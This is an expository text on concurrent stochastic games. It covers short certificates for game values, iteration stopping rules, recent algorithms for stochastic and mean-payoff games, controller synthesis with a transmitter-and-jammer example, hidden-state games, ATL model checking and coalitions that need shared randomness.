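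In games that may never end, the check uses the discounted values. The discounted operator has a single fixed point, so any lower bound that does not fall when the operator is applied once lies below that fixed point, and any upper bound that does not rise lies above it. Asadi and Chatterjee include a lower and an upper bound for each player's strategy, and the check requires the two resulting intervals to have length at most ε/2 and to overlap in every state. The value then lies between the lower bound for player 1's strategy and the upper bound for player 2's, which are at most ε apart.

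The discount factor has the form λ = 1 − 2^(−2ᴮ), where B is polynomial in the size of the input. The checker has to compute exactly with numbers like this. Floating-point numbers are unsuitable because ½ and 2^(−2ⁿ) are both short in floating-point notation, but their difference has 2ⁿ − 1 significant binary digits.

Asadi and Chatterjee instead write each number as a short sum of signed powers of two, with the exponents in binary. The difference above then has two terms. To add two numbers, the checker joins their lists of terms, and to multiply them it multiplies every term of one by every term of the other. To find the sign of a sum, it first combines terms with equal exponents. For example,

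2⁻³ + 2⁻³ − 2⁻² + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻² − 2⁻² + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

When all the exponents are different, the largest term is greater in absolute value than all the others combined, so the sum has the same sign as that term. Fractions such as ⅓ can't be written as a finite sum of this kind, but they appear only as probabilities and rewards in the input, and the checker can clear their denominators.

### Why short bounds exist

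The remaining step is to show that every game has a short certificate. To construct its strategies, Asadi and Chatterjee take optimal strategies of the discounted game, drop the smallest probabilities and round the others to polynomially many significant digits.

The bounds are harder because rounding each value separately does not work. Suppose the only transition from s leads to t. Then the discounted value of s is λ times that of t, and a lower bound L must satisfy L(s) ≤ λL(t). The two values are so close that rounding would usually make them equal, which violates the inequality.

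Asadi and Chatterjee round the gaps between the values v(s), where v(s) now stands for the discounted value of state s under the fixed strategy. They list the different values in increasing order, shrink each gap by a factor just below 1 and truncate it to polynomially many significant digits. The bound L(s) is the sum of the rounded gaps below v(s), so it has few terms even if some gaps are doubly exponentially small. They shrink the lower gaps slightly more than the higher ones, so L(s) = f(v(s)) for an increasing, convex function f with f(0) = 0.

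These properties make the bound pass the check. When player 1's strategy is fixed, v(s) is at most λ times the expected value of the next state t, for every move of player 2. Outside the target, we therefore have

f(v(s)) ≤ f(λ · E[v(t)]) ≤ λ · f(E[v(t)]) ≤ λ · E[f(v(t))].

The first step holds because f is increasing, the second because f is convex with f(0) = 0, and the third because a convex function of an average is at most the average of its values. The slopes of f lie between 1 − ε/2 and 1, so each bound is within ε/2 of the value. The same construction applied to 1 − v gives the upper bounds.

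A short certificate proves an approximation correct, but the theorem gives no fast way to find it. Trying all possible certificates takes exponential time.

### When to stop an iteration

Value iteration and strategy improvement produce estimates that rise towards the value, and neither needs certificates of this kind. In the cold game, both give the same estimates, ½, 4/7, 7/12 and so on, because player 2's best reply to each improved strategy is to throw at once. Strategy improvement also returns a strategy that guarantees the current estimate, so player 1 can stop the computation at any time and use that strategy.

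Neither method by itself gives the distance between the estimate and the value. A small change in the estimate from one step to the next does not guarantee a small error. In the original hide-or-run, the estimate after k steps is k/(k + 1), and the next step adds 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). A program that stops when a step adds less than one millionth will stop after about 1,000 steps, when the error is still about one thousandth.

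A second iteration from above gives a reliable rule. For the cold game, starting from 0 and from 1 gives:

| Steps | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 7/12 | 10/17 |
| 4 | 24/41 | 17/29 |

After four steps the bounds are about 0.5854 and 0.5862, so either one is within 0.001 of the value.

The upper iteration does not always converge to the value, however. In the slippery variant of hide-or-run, it stays at 1 although the value is ½, because the upper estimate counts hiding forever as a win. A sound method has to correct this, for example by lowering the estimate to the best that player 1 can expect when he leaves the hiding state, which is ½ if player 2 waits.

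In 2025, Grobelna and colleagues developed such a two-sided iteration for concurrent games. It stops when the two bounds are within ε of each other, which guarantees the accuracy of the answer but not the speed. On Purgatory, the lower bound still takes doubly exponentially many steps.

### Turn-based games in 2026

The theory of turn-based games changed within a few weeks in autumn 2026. A simple stochastic game is a turn-based reachability game with random transitions. Deciding whether its value is at least α is in both NP and coNP, but for decades nobody could find a polynomial-time algorithm.

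The same was true of mean-payoff games, in which two players take turns moving along the edges of a weighted graph and compete over the long-run average weight per step. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) still reported that the fastest algorithms either take subexponential time or take polynomial time only when the weights are small whole numbers.

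On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of results by an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A quasipolynomial running time is one like n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games, the bound is 2^(O((log L)²)), where L is the length of the input.

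Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar bound by a more general route. They consider any function f that maps lists of d numbers between 0 and 1 to lists of the same kind and is a contraction. This means that when two lists differ by at most r in every entry, their images differ by at most (1 − γ)r, for some fixed γ > 0. Their algorithm finds the unique fixed point of f to within ε in at most

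(log(1/(γε)))^(C · log² d)

operations, where C is a constant. Applying f again and again would need about 1/γ steps for every constant factor of accuracy, which is exponential when γ is exponentially small.

The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and shortens its sides by an eighth in each round. For each entry, it must determine which of the two opposite faces it can move inwards without losing the fixed point. Suppose x differs most from the fixed point in entry i. Since f shrinks the largest error, f(x) is closer to the fixed point in that entry, so the change from x to f(x) points in the right direction there. In the other entries it may point the wrong way, and i is unknown. Soleymani and Farina get weak information about the faces by solving problems with half as many entries, and combine many such answers by majority vote.

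*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) improved the search in November. It adapts a procedure from OpenAI's preprint on linear programming, dated November 24, to find the fixed point in time polynomial in d, log(1/γ) and log(1/ε). Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that an algorithm with this running time would solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists among that week's results a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information, the turn-based kind.

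The main theorem of Lu and colleagues gives a bound on the number of arithmetic operations that does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The exponent in this bound grows with the number of random vertices, so the bound is polynomial only when that number is fixed.

### Why concurrent reachability is still harder

Simultaneous moves alone are not the obstacle. Shapley's discounted games also have them, and their value operator is a contraction with γ = 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor. If λ is given in binary as part of the input, log(1/γ) is at most polynomial in the input size, so the new algorithms approximate the values of these games as quickly as those of turn-based games.

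For concurrent reachability games, the discount factor λ has to be much closer to 1. For example, the generalised Purgatory game with 20 terraces and two numbers has value 1, but player 2 can keep player 1's probability of winning within 10³⁰⁰ rounds to at most 0.003. A later win is worth at most λ^(10³⁰⁰). Even if 1 − λ = 10⁻²⁹⁹, this is only about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, so the discounted value is below 0.004, far from the true value of 1.

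With 60 terraces, the same argument shows that 1/(1 − λ) needs about a billion binary digits, and the number of digits doubles with every two further terraces. The general bound of Asadi and Chatterjee uses γ = 2^(−2ᴮ), so that log(1/γ) = 2ᴮ. If we substitute this into the bound of Soleymani and Farina, the running time becomes at least

(2ᴮ)^(C · log² d) = 2^(B · C · log² d),

which is exponential in B. The polynomial bound of Lu and colleagues becomes exponential for the same reason, because it is a polynomial in 2ᴮ.

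The method of Lu and colleagues works for every operator that never increases the largest difference between two estimates, including the undiscounted operator of a reachability game. It finds, in polynomial time, an estimate that one application of the operator barely changes. Without discounting, such an estimate need not be close to the value, as hide-or-run and its slippery variant showed. With discounting, the error is at most the change divided by γ, so when γ is doubly exponentially small, the change must be too for this bound to guarantee a small error.

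Nobody has shown that approximating the value of a concurrent reachability game requires more than polynomial time. The lower bound Asadi and Chatterjee give is that approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which had a polynomial-time algorithm by the end of November.

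## Designing controllers as a game against the environment

Engineers use these games to design controllers. Player 1 is the controller. Player 2 stands for everything the controller cannot decide, such as the behaviour of the machine it controls (the "plant", in control theory), its users or an attacker. De Alfaro and colleagues describe the correspondence as follows:

| In the game | In the control problem |
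|---|---|
| player 1 | controller |
| player 2 | plant or environment |
| target set | desired condition |
| winning strategy | control program |
| winning states | controllable states |

Given a transition table for the system, the algorithms for the three kinds of winning find the controllable states and a control program for those states.

### Supervisory control and reactive synthesis

Two research traditions had arrived at this view by the end of the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham founded one of them, the theory of supervisory control, and surveyed it in 1989 in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. In this theory, a plant produces events such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". A supervisor observes the events and can forbid some of them, but not others, such as a breakdown or the loss of a packet.

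One example is a maze of five rooms in which a cat and a mouse use separate one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals from being in the same room and ensure that they can always return to their starting rooms, while leaving them as much freedom as possible. The joint system has 25 states, but the supervisor needs only one bit of memory. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. Once one has left, the supervisor shuts the other in.

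This model always has a least restrictive supervisor, which Ramadge and Wonham compute as a greatest fixed point. If the plant has m states and the description of permitted behaviour has n, the computation takes at most mn steps, each taking polynomial time. However, m grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

Alonzo Church asked in 1957 for a way to construct a digital system automatically from a logical specification. Pnueli and Rosner studied this problem for programs that interact with an environment in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989). According to Piterman's *Reactive Synthesis* (2022), methods from 1984 had ignored the adversarial side of the problem and checked only whether some behaviour satisfies the specification. Such a check can succeed even if the program works only when the environment cooperates.

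Pnueli and Rosner showed that designing a controller against an adversarial environment is complete for doubly exponential time when the specification is a formula of temporal logic. This is consistent with the polynomial-time algorithms for reachability games, because their running time is polynomial in the size of the game's transition table, which can be enormous even when the formula is short.

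### Who moves first

Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) describe a reactive module as working in computation cycles, with each output depending on past inputs. If the environment runs on the same clock, each side sets its output for a cycle without seeing the other's, so simultaneous moves are the right model. In an asynchronous system, a scheduler lets one component act at a time, so a turn-based game is enough.

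Modeling the order of moves incorrectly may produce a design that is too cautious or one that does not work. If the model lets the environment see the controller's current move, it is pessimistic, but any strategy that wins in it also wins when the moves are simultaneous. If the model lets the controller see the environment's current move, the resulting program may depend on information that the real controller does not have.

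The controller's random choices must also be unpredictable. If the controller uses a pseudo-random generator and an attacker learns the seed, the attacker can predict each move, as if the controller had moved first.

Simultaneous events cause difficulties in supervisory control too. Ramadge and Wonham note that a least restrictive supervisor may no longer exist when events can occur at the same time. For example, if two events are harmless separately but harmful together, the supervisor can prevent the harm by forbidding either one, and neither choice is less restrictive than the other.

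### A transmitter and a jammer

Suppose a sensor (player 1) has to send one alarm message to a base station with three receivers, one each on channels 1, 2 and 3. In each time slot, the sensor sends on one channel and a jammer (player 2) jams one. If they choose different channels, the message gets through. If a transmission is jammed on channel 1, only that slot is lost. If a transmission is jammed on channel 2 or 3, the receiver on that channel breaks.

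The states "three", "two" and "one" give the number of working receivers. In "three", the next state is:

| | jam 1 | jam 2 | jam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| send on 1 | three | delivered | delivered |
| send on 2 | delivered | two | delivered |
| send on 3 | delivered | delivered | two |

After a break, the remaining fragile receiver gets the number 2. In "two", the next state is:

| | jam 1 | jam 2 |
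|---|---|---|
| send on 1 | two | delivered |
| send on 2 | delivered | one |

In state "one", the transmitter can only send on channel 1. If the jammer jams that channel, the play stays in "one", and if she pauses, the message gets through. The target is the absorbing state "delivered".

The three algorithms give these answers:

- Sure winning: only "delivered". Whichever channel the transmitter picks, the jammer may pick the same one.
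- Almost-sure winning: again only "delivered". The jammer can block the transmitter forever in "one", so in "two" he has to give up channel 2. She can then always jam channel 1, so the algorithm removes "two" as well. This makes both fragile channels too risky in "three", and the algorithm removes that state last.
- Limit-sure winning: "delivered", "two" and "three". In "two", the transmitter uses the fragile channel with a small probability, as player 1 runs in hide-or-run.

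From state "two", the controller can win with probability 0.9975 by using the fragile channel with probability 0.0025 in each slot. If the jammer always jams channel 1, the controller needs 400 slots on average to win.

A second fragile receiver shortens the wait considerably. Suppose he uses each fragile channel with probability 0.1 in "three" and the remaining one with probability 0.025 in "two".

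- If she always jams channel 1, he gets through with probability 0.2 per slot, after 5 slots on average.
- If she jams a fragile channel in "three", he gets through at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise that receiver breaks, and she can either delay him for another 40 slots on average by jamming channel 1 or break the second receiver with probability 0.025 by jamming channel 2.

In the second case, the expected time until the message gets through or only one receiver is left is at most 1 + 0.1 · 40 = 5 slots. Both fragile receivers break with probability at most 0.1 · 0.025 = 0.0025, so he still wins with probability at least 0.9975.

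The engineer can also change the design to get a stronger guarantee:

| Change | Answer from "three" | Control program | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | limit-sure | use fragile channels rarely | depends on the accepted risk |
| make one fragile receiver sturdy | almost-sure | toss a fair coin between the sturdy channels | at most 2 slots on average, no fixed limit |
| jammer's battery lasts for b slots | sure | always send on channel 1 | at most b + 1 slots |

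With a sure win, the engineer can promise a deadline, and the program needs no source of randomness. With an almost-sure win, the engineer can't promise a deadline, but in this example the chance that the message is still undelivered after ten slots is below 0.001. With a limit-sure win, the engineer has to decide how large a risk of permanent failure to accept, then check whether the resulting wait is acceptable.

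Research on jamming commonly assumes that the jammer has a limited battery. *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks* analyses such a jammer, who jams a channel whenever the probability of a successful transmission there exceeds a threshold. The jammer knows the transmitter's probabilities but not his current random choice, just like player 2 when player 1 commits to a strategy.

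### Is the environment really hostile?

A worst-case design can be too cautious, because most environments do not work against the controller. Ordinary radio interference, for example, is not directed at the worst channel. *Control over adversarial packet-dropping communication networks revisited* (2014) points out that even a jammer may have other aims. She may prefer to avoid switching channels or to stay undetected. In the example, the state "one" has value 0, although the message would probably get through ordinary interference eventually.

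The main argument for designing for the worst case is that the engineer doesn't need to know how the environment behaves. A winning strategy works against every behaviour that the model allows, including harmless ones. The environment doesn't need to be hostile to prevent a sure win, because player 2 can do so by choosing all her moves at random.

If no controller wins in the worst case, the engineer can add an assumption about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) compute one from the game graph in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*. The assumption should be as weak as possible. It should also restrict only the environment, because otherwise the controller might satisfy its specification by violating the assumption. In the state "one", it is enough to assume that the jammer pauses at least once. The transmitter then wins surely by sending in every slot, but this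 guarantee holds only if the assumption is true.

*Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* instead synthesizes a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy against each possible environment. Sending in every slot is dominant in the state "one" because it succeeds as soon as the jammer pauses, and if she never pauses, no strategy succeeds.

### A radio model with uncertain probabilities

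Engineers often know transition probabilities only approximately, for example from measurements. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) represents each probability as an interval and assumes that "nature" chooses the values that are worst for player 1.

For each pair of moves, their algorithm first gives every successor its minimum probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the successors with the lowest values, up to their maximum probabilities. For example, suppose one successor has value 0.2 and a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other has value 0.9 and a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. In the worst case each has probability 0.5, so player 1's expected value is 0.55. With the midpoints of the intervals, it would be 0.62.

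He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. They also state in a lemma that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. This does not hold for all reachability games, because player 1 has no optimal strategy in hide-or-run. The result about the order of moves does not depend on this claim.

He and Parker implemented the method in the model checker PRISM-games and tested it on several systems, including a radio user who competes with a jammer. With four channels and six time slots, the value is 0.84 if the probabilities are known exactly and 0.80 if only intervals are known. The program stops when its estimates change little from one step to the next, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a particular accuracy.

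For the same case study with exact probabilities, *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives these model sizes:

| Channels | Slots | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 531 | 45,004 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,623 | 174,796 |
| 6 | 6 | 1,061 | 318,392 |
| 6 | 12 | 3,245 | 1,240,376 |

Going from four to six channels with six slots doubles the number of states but multiplies the number of transitions by seven.

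He and Parker require every possible transition to have a positive minimum probability. The probability intervals therefore do not change which transitions are possible, so the three sets of winning states also stay the same.

### Pursuit and evasion

De Alfaro and colleagues name pursuit-evasion games, which Rufus Isaacs studied in the 1960s, as another application. In the game of cops and robbers, one player moves one or more cops along the edges of a graph and the other moves a robber. In the classical version, the players take turns and see each other's last move. *Simultaneously Moving Cops and Robbers* (Konstantinidis and Kehagias, 2015) studies the version in which they move at the same time. In this version, a cop also catches the robber if the two try to swap places.

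The cops need the same number of players to catch the robber whether the two sides take turns or move simultaneously, but in the simultaneous version they catch the robber with probability 1 rather than with certainty. Suppose that enough cops are available to catch the robber within T rounds when the sides take turns. In the simultaneous game, the cops guess the robber's next move at random and reply as if they had seen it. On a graph with n vertices, each guess is right with probability at least 1/n, so T guesses in a row are right with probability at least 1/nᵀ. After a wrong guess, the cops can start again because they can win from every position, and with probability 1 they eventually guess right T times in a row.

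Conversely, if the robber can escape forever in the turn-based game, it can also escape in the simultaneous one. It stays put for one round and then always replies to the cops' previous move.

The proof bounds the expected capture time by T · nᵀ rounds, but the actual time can be shorter. On a triangle with one cop, T = 1 and n = 3, so the bound is 3 rounds. If the cop moves to the robber's vertex, it catches a robber that stays or tries to swap places. If it moves to the third vertex, it catches a robber that flees there. This is the left-or-right game again, and a cop that chooses between the two moves with a fair coin catches the robber in an expected 2 rounds.

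### Repeated and mixed goals

Many controllers have to do more than reach a target once. A server, for example, has to answer requests again and again, which is a Büchi goal. Other systems have to stay in a given set of states from some round on, which is a co-Büchi goal. Parity goals include both kinds. They assign each state a number, and player 1 wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

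De Alfaro and Henzinger gave algorithms for all of these goals in 2000. For a game of size n, and with 2m different numbers in the parity case, the running times are, up to constant factors:

| Goal | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| reachability | n | n² | n² |
| Büchi | n² | n² | n² |
| co-Büchi | n² | n³ | n³ |
| parity | n²ᵐ | n²ᵐ⁺¹ | n²ᵐ⁺¹ |

For co-Büchi goals, player 1 has to balance two risks. De Alfaro and Henzinger distinguish transitions that bring success, transitions that bring failure and "nuisance" transitions, which harm him only if they happen infinitely often. For example, suppose that a server should eventually run without restarts:

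| | light load | heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| keep settings | restart, then try again | stable for good |
| change settings | stable for good | permanent crash |

If the controller never changes the settings, the environment can force restarts forever by keeping the load light. If the controller changes them with probability ε in each round, the server crashes with probability at most ε. If the load stays light, the server restarts (1 − ε)/ε times on average before it becomes stable, or 99 times when ε = 0.01.

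The limit-sure algorithm therefore tests two conditions at once. As in reachability games, player 1 must be able to make the ratio of the probability of success to that of failure as large as he wants. However large he makes this ratio, the probability of success must also be at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability of a nuisance. This fraction may be tiny, because any finite number of restarts is acceptable. Parity goals with more numbers need longer chains of such conditions.

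In *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (2008), Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger filled the gaps in the 2000 paper for limit-sure winning. Their abstract gives a running time of order n²ᵐ⁺², and they show that the problem is in both NP and coNP. Also in 2008, Chatterjee and colleagues translated concurrent limit-sure parity games into turn-based ones, so any faster algorithm for turn-based parity games also speeds up the concurrent case. The translation is exponential in the number of moves per state, so it helps mainly when each state has few moves.

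A winning strategy for a parity goal may need both unlimited memory and arbitrarily small probabilities, which no real controller can provide. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* shows that a memoryless controller can win from the same states as one with finite memory, and that choosing uniformly among suitable moves is enough when the precision of the probabilities is limited.

*Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* studies the goal of bringing the long-run average reward per round arbitrarily close to its maximum. An algorithm finds the almost-sure winning states in quadratic time, but even almost-sure winning strategies can need doubly exponential patience, meaning that they must play some moves with tiny but positive probability.

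Goals can also conflict. Suppose a device can try to send a message as often as it likes, succeeding with probability ½ each time, but must be certain to shut down eventually. If it stops after k attempts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. It can't reach probability 1, because that would require trying until it succeeds, and it might then never shut down. This is the one-player gap between almost-sure and limit-sure winning mentioned earlier, from *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*.

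### Hidden states

The algorithms so far assume that the controller always knows the current state, but real controllers often have only partial information. Without acknowledgements from the base station, for example, the transmitter cannot tell which receivers still work.

The controller can track the set of states that the system might be in, but n states have 2ⁿ subsets. Even this set may not contain enough information. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) gives an example in which player 1 sees everything and player 2 sees nothing. To win with probability 1 using a deterministic strategy, player 1 must alternate between two moves while the set of states that player 2 considers possible stays the same.

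*Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) summarises the complexity of almost-sure reachability with hidden states. The following table adds the case in which player 1 sees nothing and has no opponent, so that only chance is against him:

| What the players see | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|
| both see the state | quadratic time | quadratic time |
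| only player 2 sees the state fully | complete for exponential time | undecidable |
| neither sees the state fully | complete for doubly exponential time | undecidable |
| player 1 sees nothing, no opponent | complete for polynomial memory | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. A player who sees nothing has to fix his sequence of moves in advance. The limit-sure question, also called the value 1 problem, is whether, for every ε > 0, some such sequence reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) shows that this is undecidable even for an absorbing target. According to *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011), it remains undecidable even with only one random transition. The games in the second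 and third rows include this case, so the question is undecidable for them too.

Some of the theory still holds when both players observe the game only partially. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove that either player 1 can reach the target with positive probability against every strategy of player 2, or player 2 has a strategy that keeps the play out of the target with probability 1.

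Some restricted versions of the value 1 problem are decidable, such as the one for leaktight automata. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) compares several partial algorithms and concludes that the Markov Monoid Algorithm gives the right answer for the widest class of automata.

An engineer can instead limit the controller's memory. With a suitably small memory and no opponent, limit-sure reachability is NP-complete, as *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows. For parity goals, almost-sure winning with hidden states is undecidable in general. But Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (2014) that the problem is EXPTIME-complete if only player 1's view is limited and he must use finite memory. They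 also show that exponentially large memory is enough and sometimes necessary.

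## Several agents: coalitions, shared randomness and equilibria

A controller and its environment are two players, but many systems have more, such as robots sharing a warehouse or radios sharing a channel. A *concurrent game structure* models such a system with a finite set of states and any number k of agents. In each state, every agent has at least one move, all agents choose at the same time, and the k moves together determine the next state. Labels mark the states in which a given fact holds, for example that a train is inside a gate.

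A *coalition* is a set of agents with a common goal. To find out what it can achieve against everyone else, we merge its members into player 1 and the other agents into player 2. A move of player 1 is then a list of moves, one for each member. If ten agents have three moves each, a coalition of four becomes a player with 3⁴ = 81 moves, and the other six become a player with 3⁶ = 729 moves. The states and transitions stay the same, so the two-player algorithms still apply.

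The moves can also encode what an agent knows when it chooses. In an example from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a process may switch a variable x from 0 to 1, and the environment sets a variable y in the same step. If the environment chooses without seeing the new x, it has two moves, 0 and 1. If it sees the new x, it has four: always 0, always 1, the same as x, and the opposite of x. The possible plays are the same in both versions, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second.

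### A logic for coalitions

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a language for statements about what coalitions can enforce. Its central operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p

is true in a state if the members of A have deterministic strategies under which every possible play eventually reaches a state where p holds, whatever the other agents do. This is sure winning with target p. Other formulas replace F ("eventually") with X ("in the next state"), G ("always") or U ("until"). If A contains all agents, the formula means that some play reaches p. If A is empty, it means that every play does.

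Formulas can contain other formulas, so ATL can express that one agent can reach a state in which another agent has a certain power. Older logics can quantify only over all plays or some play. For a memory shared by several processors, for example, older logics can express that processor a can always eventually read if all the processors cooperate, whereas ATL can express that a can do so whatever the others do.

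A small turn-based example from the same paper has a train and a gate controller:

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| away | train | away, requesting |
| requesting | controller | cleared, away, requesting |
| cleared | train | inside, away |
| inside | controller | inside, away |

Suppose we want to check that whenever the train is outside the gate, it can get to a state where it has requested entry and the controller alone decides whether to clear it. The algorithm evaluates the innermost parts of the formula first and labels each state with the parts that are true there:

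| Part of the formula | True in |
|---|---|
| the controller can force "cleared" | requesting, cleared |
| the controller can avoid "cleared" for ever | away, requesting, inside |
| the train has requested entry and both lines above hold | requesting |
| the train can force the line above | away, requesting, cleared |
| if the train is outside, the line above holds | all states |
| the line above holds for ever in every play | all states |

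The first and fourth lines are reachability games, which the sure-winning algorithm solves by growing a set from the target. They differ only in that player 1 is the controller in one and the train in the other. The second and last lines are goals of the form "for ever", so the algorithm shrinks a set instead. Each part of a formula takes one computation that is linear in the size of the table, so checking a formula of length ℓ on a structure with m table entries takes time proportional to m · ℓ.

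If the train cannot force its way in, the controller may still be unable to keep it out, because with deterministic strategies a game may have no winner. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, trace an error in an earlier complexity result to an algorithm that treated "A has no strategy for p" as if it meant "the other agents have a strategy against p".

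The train cannot force its way in from "away", because the controller can deny every request. Under a strong fairness rule, the controller must eventually grant a request that the train makes infinitely often, so the train can get in by asking repeatedly. A weak fairness rule does not help, because it applies only while a request stays pending, and the controller can end each request by sending the train away. Model checking still takes polynomial time with weak fairness rules but is PSPACE-complete with strong ones.

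ATL also inherits the limits of sure winning, so in left-or-right the formula "player 1 can force a hit" is false.

### What "polynomial" hides

The number of table entries is m, with one entry for each combination of moves in each state. Ten agents with three moves each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves in a single state, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. A structure with 1,000 states and ten such agents has 59 million entries. A program can go through this table in seconds, and the almost-sure algorithm, which takes at most 1,000 rounds, needs tens of billions of steps. With twenty agents, the table no longer fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

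Most real tables are highly structured, so a short description can replace them. Laroussinie and colleagues describe the transitions from a state by an ordered list of conditions, each paired with a next state. The play goes to the state paired with the first condition that the agents' moves satisfy. Suppose 40 agents each choose 0 or 1, and the play goes to "accept" if their choices satisfy a certain logical formula and to "reject" otherwise. The list has two lines, whereas the full table for this state has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) entries.

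The shorter input makes the problem harder relative to the input's length. The first 20 agents can force "accept" in one step exactly when they have a choice of bits that makes the formula true whatever the other 20 choose. Questions of this form (is there an X such that a given formula holds for all Y?) are complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which lies above NP because even checking a proposed X means checking that no Y makes the formula false. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that ATL model checking on such lists is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for Σ₂ᴾ questions.

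Model checking is easier for an older model of the same systems, the *alternating transition system*. Here a move is a set of states, and the play goes to the one state that belongs to the sets chosen by all agents. The coalition's chosen sets allow a bad state t exactly when t lies in all of them and every other agent has some set containing t, so the opponents can be checked one at a time. Solving one step is then NP-complete, and ATL model checking is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

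| How the transitions are given | One step | ATL model checking |
|---|---|---|
| full table | polynomial time | complete for polynomial time |
| sets of states | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| list of conditions | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |

These results are consistent with one another because the last two rows measure the running time against the length of a description that may be exponentially shorter than the table.

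### A coalition needs a shared coin

The merged player 1 chooses a list of moves at once, one for each agent. Separate agents can do the same when the goal is sure winning. They agree on a deterministic plan before the game, and since they all see the same history, each can carry out its own part. If the plan is random, the merged player can also correlate the moves, which separate agents may be unable to do.

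Suppose A and B form a coalition against C, and in each round all three choose 0 or 1.

- If A and B differ, the coalition loses for ever.
- If all three agree, the coalition wins.
- If A and B agree and C differs, they play another round.

If A and B both see a fair coin, tossed each round and hidden from C, they can both play what it shows. Their moves then always agree, and C matches them with probability ½ in each round, so they win with probability 1. If A and B are merged into one player, the game is left-or-right with two useless extra moves.

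Now suppose that A and B each toss a fair coin of their own. Whatever C does, the coalition wins a round with probability ¼ and loses it with probability ½, and otherwise the game continues. It therefore wins in the end with probability

¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓.

No other independent strategies guarantee more. Let A choose 0 with probability a and B with probability b in some round. They differ with probability a + b − 2ab. If a + b ≤ 1, let C choose 0. The coalition then wins the round with probability ab. Since

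4ab ≤ (a + b)² ≤ a + b,

the probability of losing, a + b − 2ab, is at least 2ab, twice the probability of winning. If a + b > 1, C chooses 1, and the same calculation works with 1 − a and 1 − b. So in every round the coalition is at least twice as likely to lose as to win, and its overall probability of winning is at most ⅓.

Memory does not help A and B. If the game continues after a round, both of them chose the opposite of C's number. C therefore knows what they played, so past rounds give A and B no shared secret.

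Determinacy also fails, because the lower value is ⅓ and the upper value is 1. In the argument above, C chooses its reply after A and B have fixed their strategies. If C has to commit first, then in each round A and B can both play the number that C is more likely to choose. They never differ and win each round with probability at least ½, so they win with probability 1.

A few shared secret bits bring A and B's guaranteed probability of winning close to 1. If they agree on ten random bits before the game, they can use one per round for ten rounds and then switch to separate coins. They fail to win in the first ten rounds with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and in that case they still win later with probability ⅓, so their guarantee is 1 − ⅔ · 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.9993.

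Only the coalition needs shared randomness. Once the coalition fixes a memoryless strategy, its opponents face a Markov decision process. They have a deterministic best reply, so each opponent can play its own part without shared randomness. Merging the opponents into one player therefore does not change what the coalition can guarantee.

A shared coin also makes it easier to decide who wins. With one, the quadratic-time algorithm for two players solves the limit-sure question. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for teams without a shared coin.

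### Checking probabilities with PRISM-games

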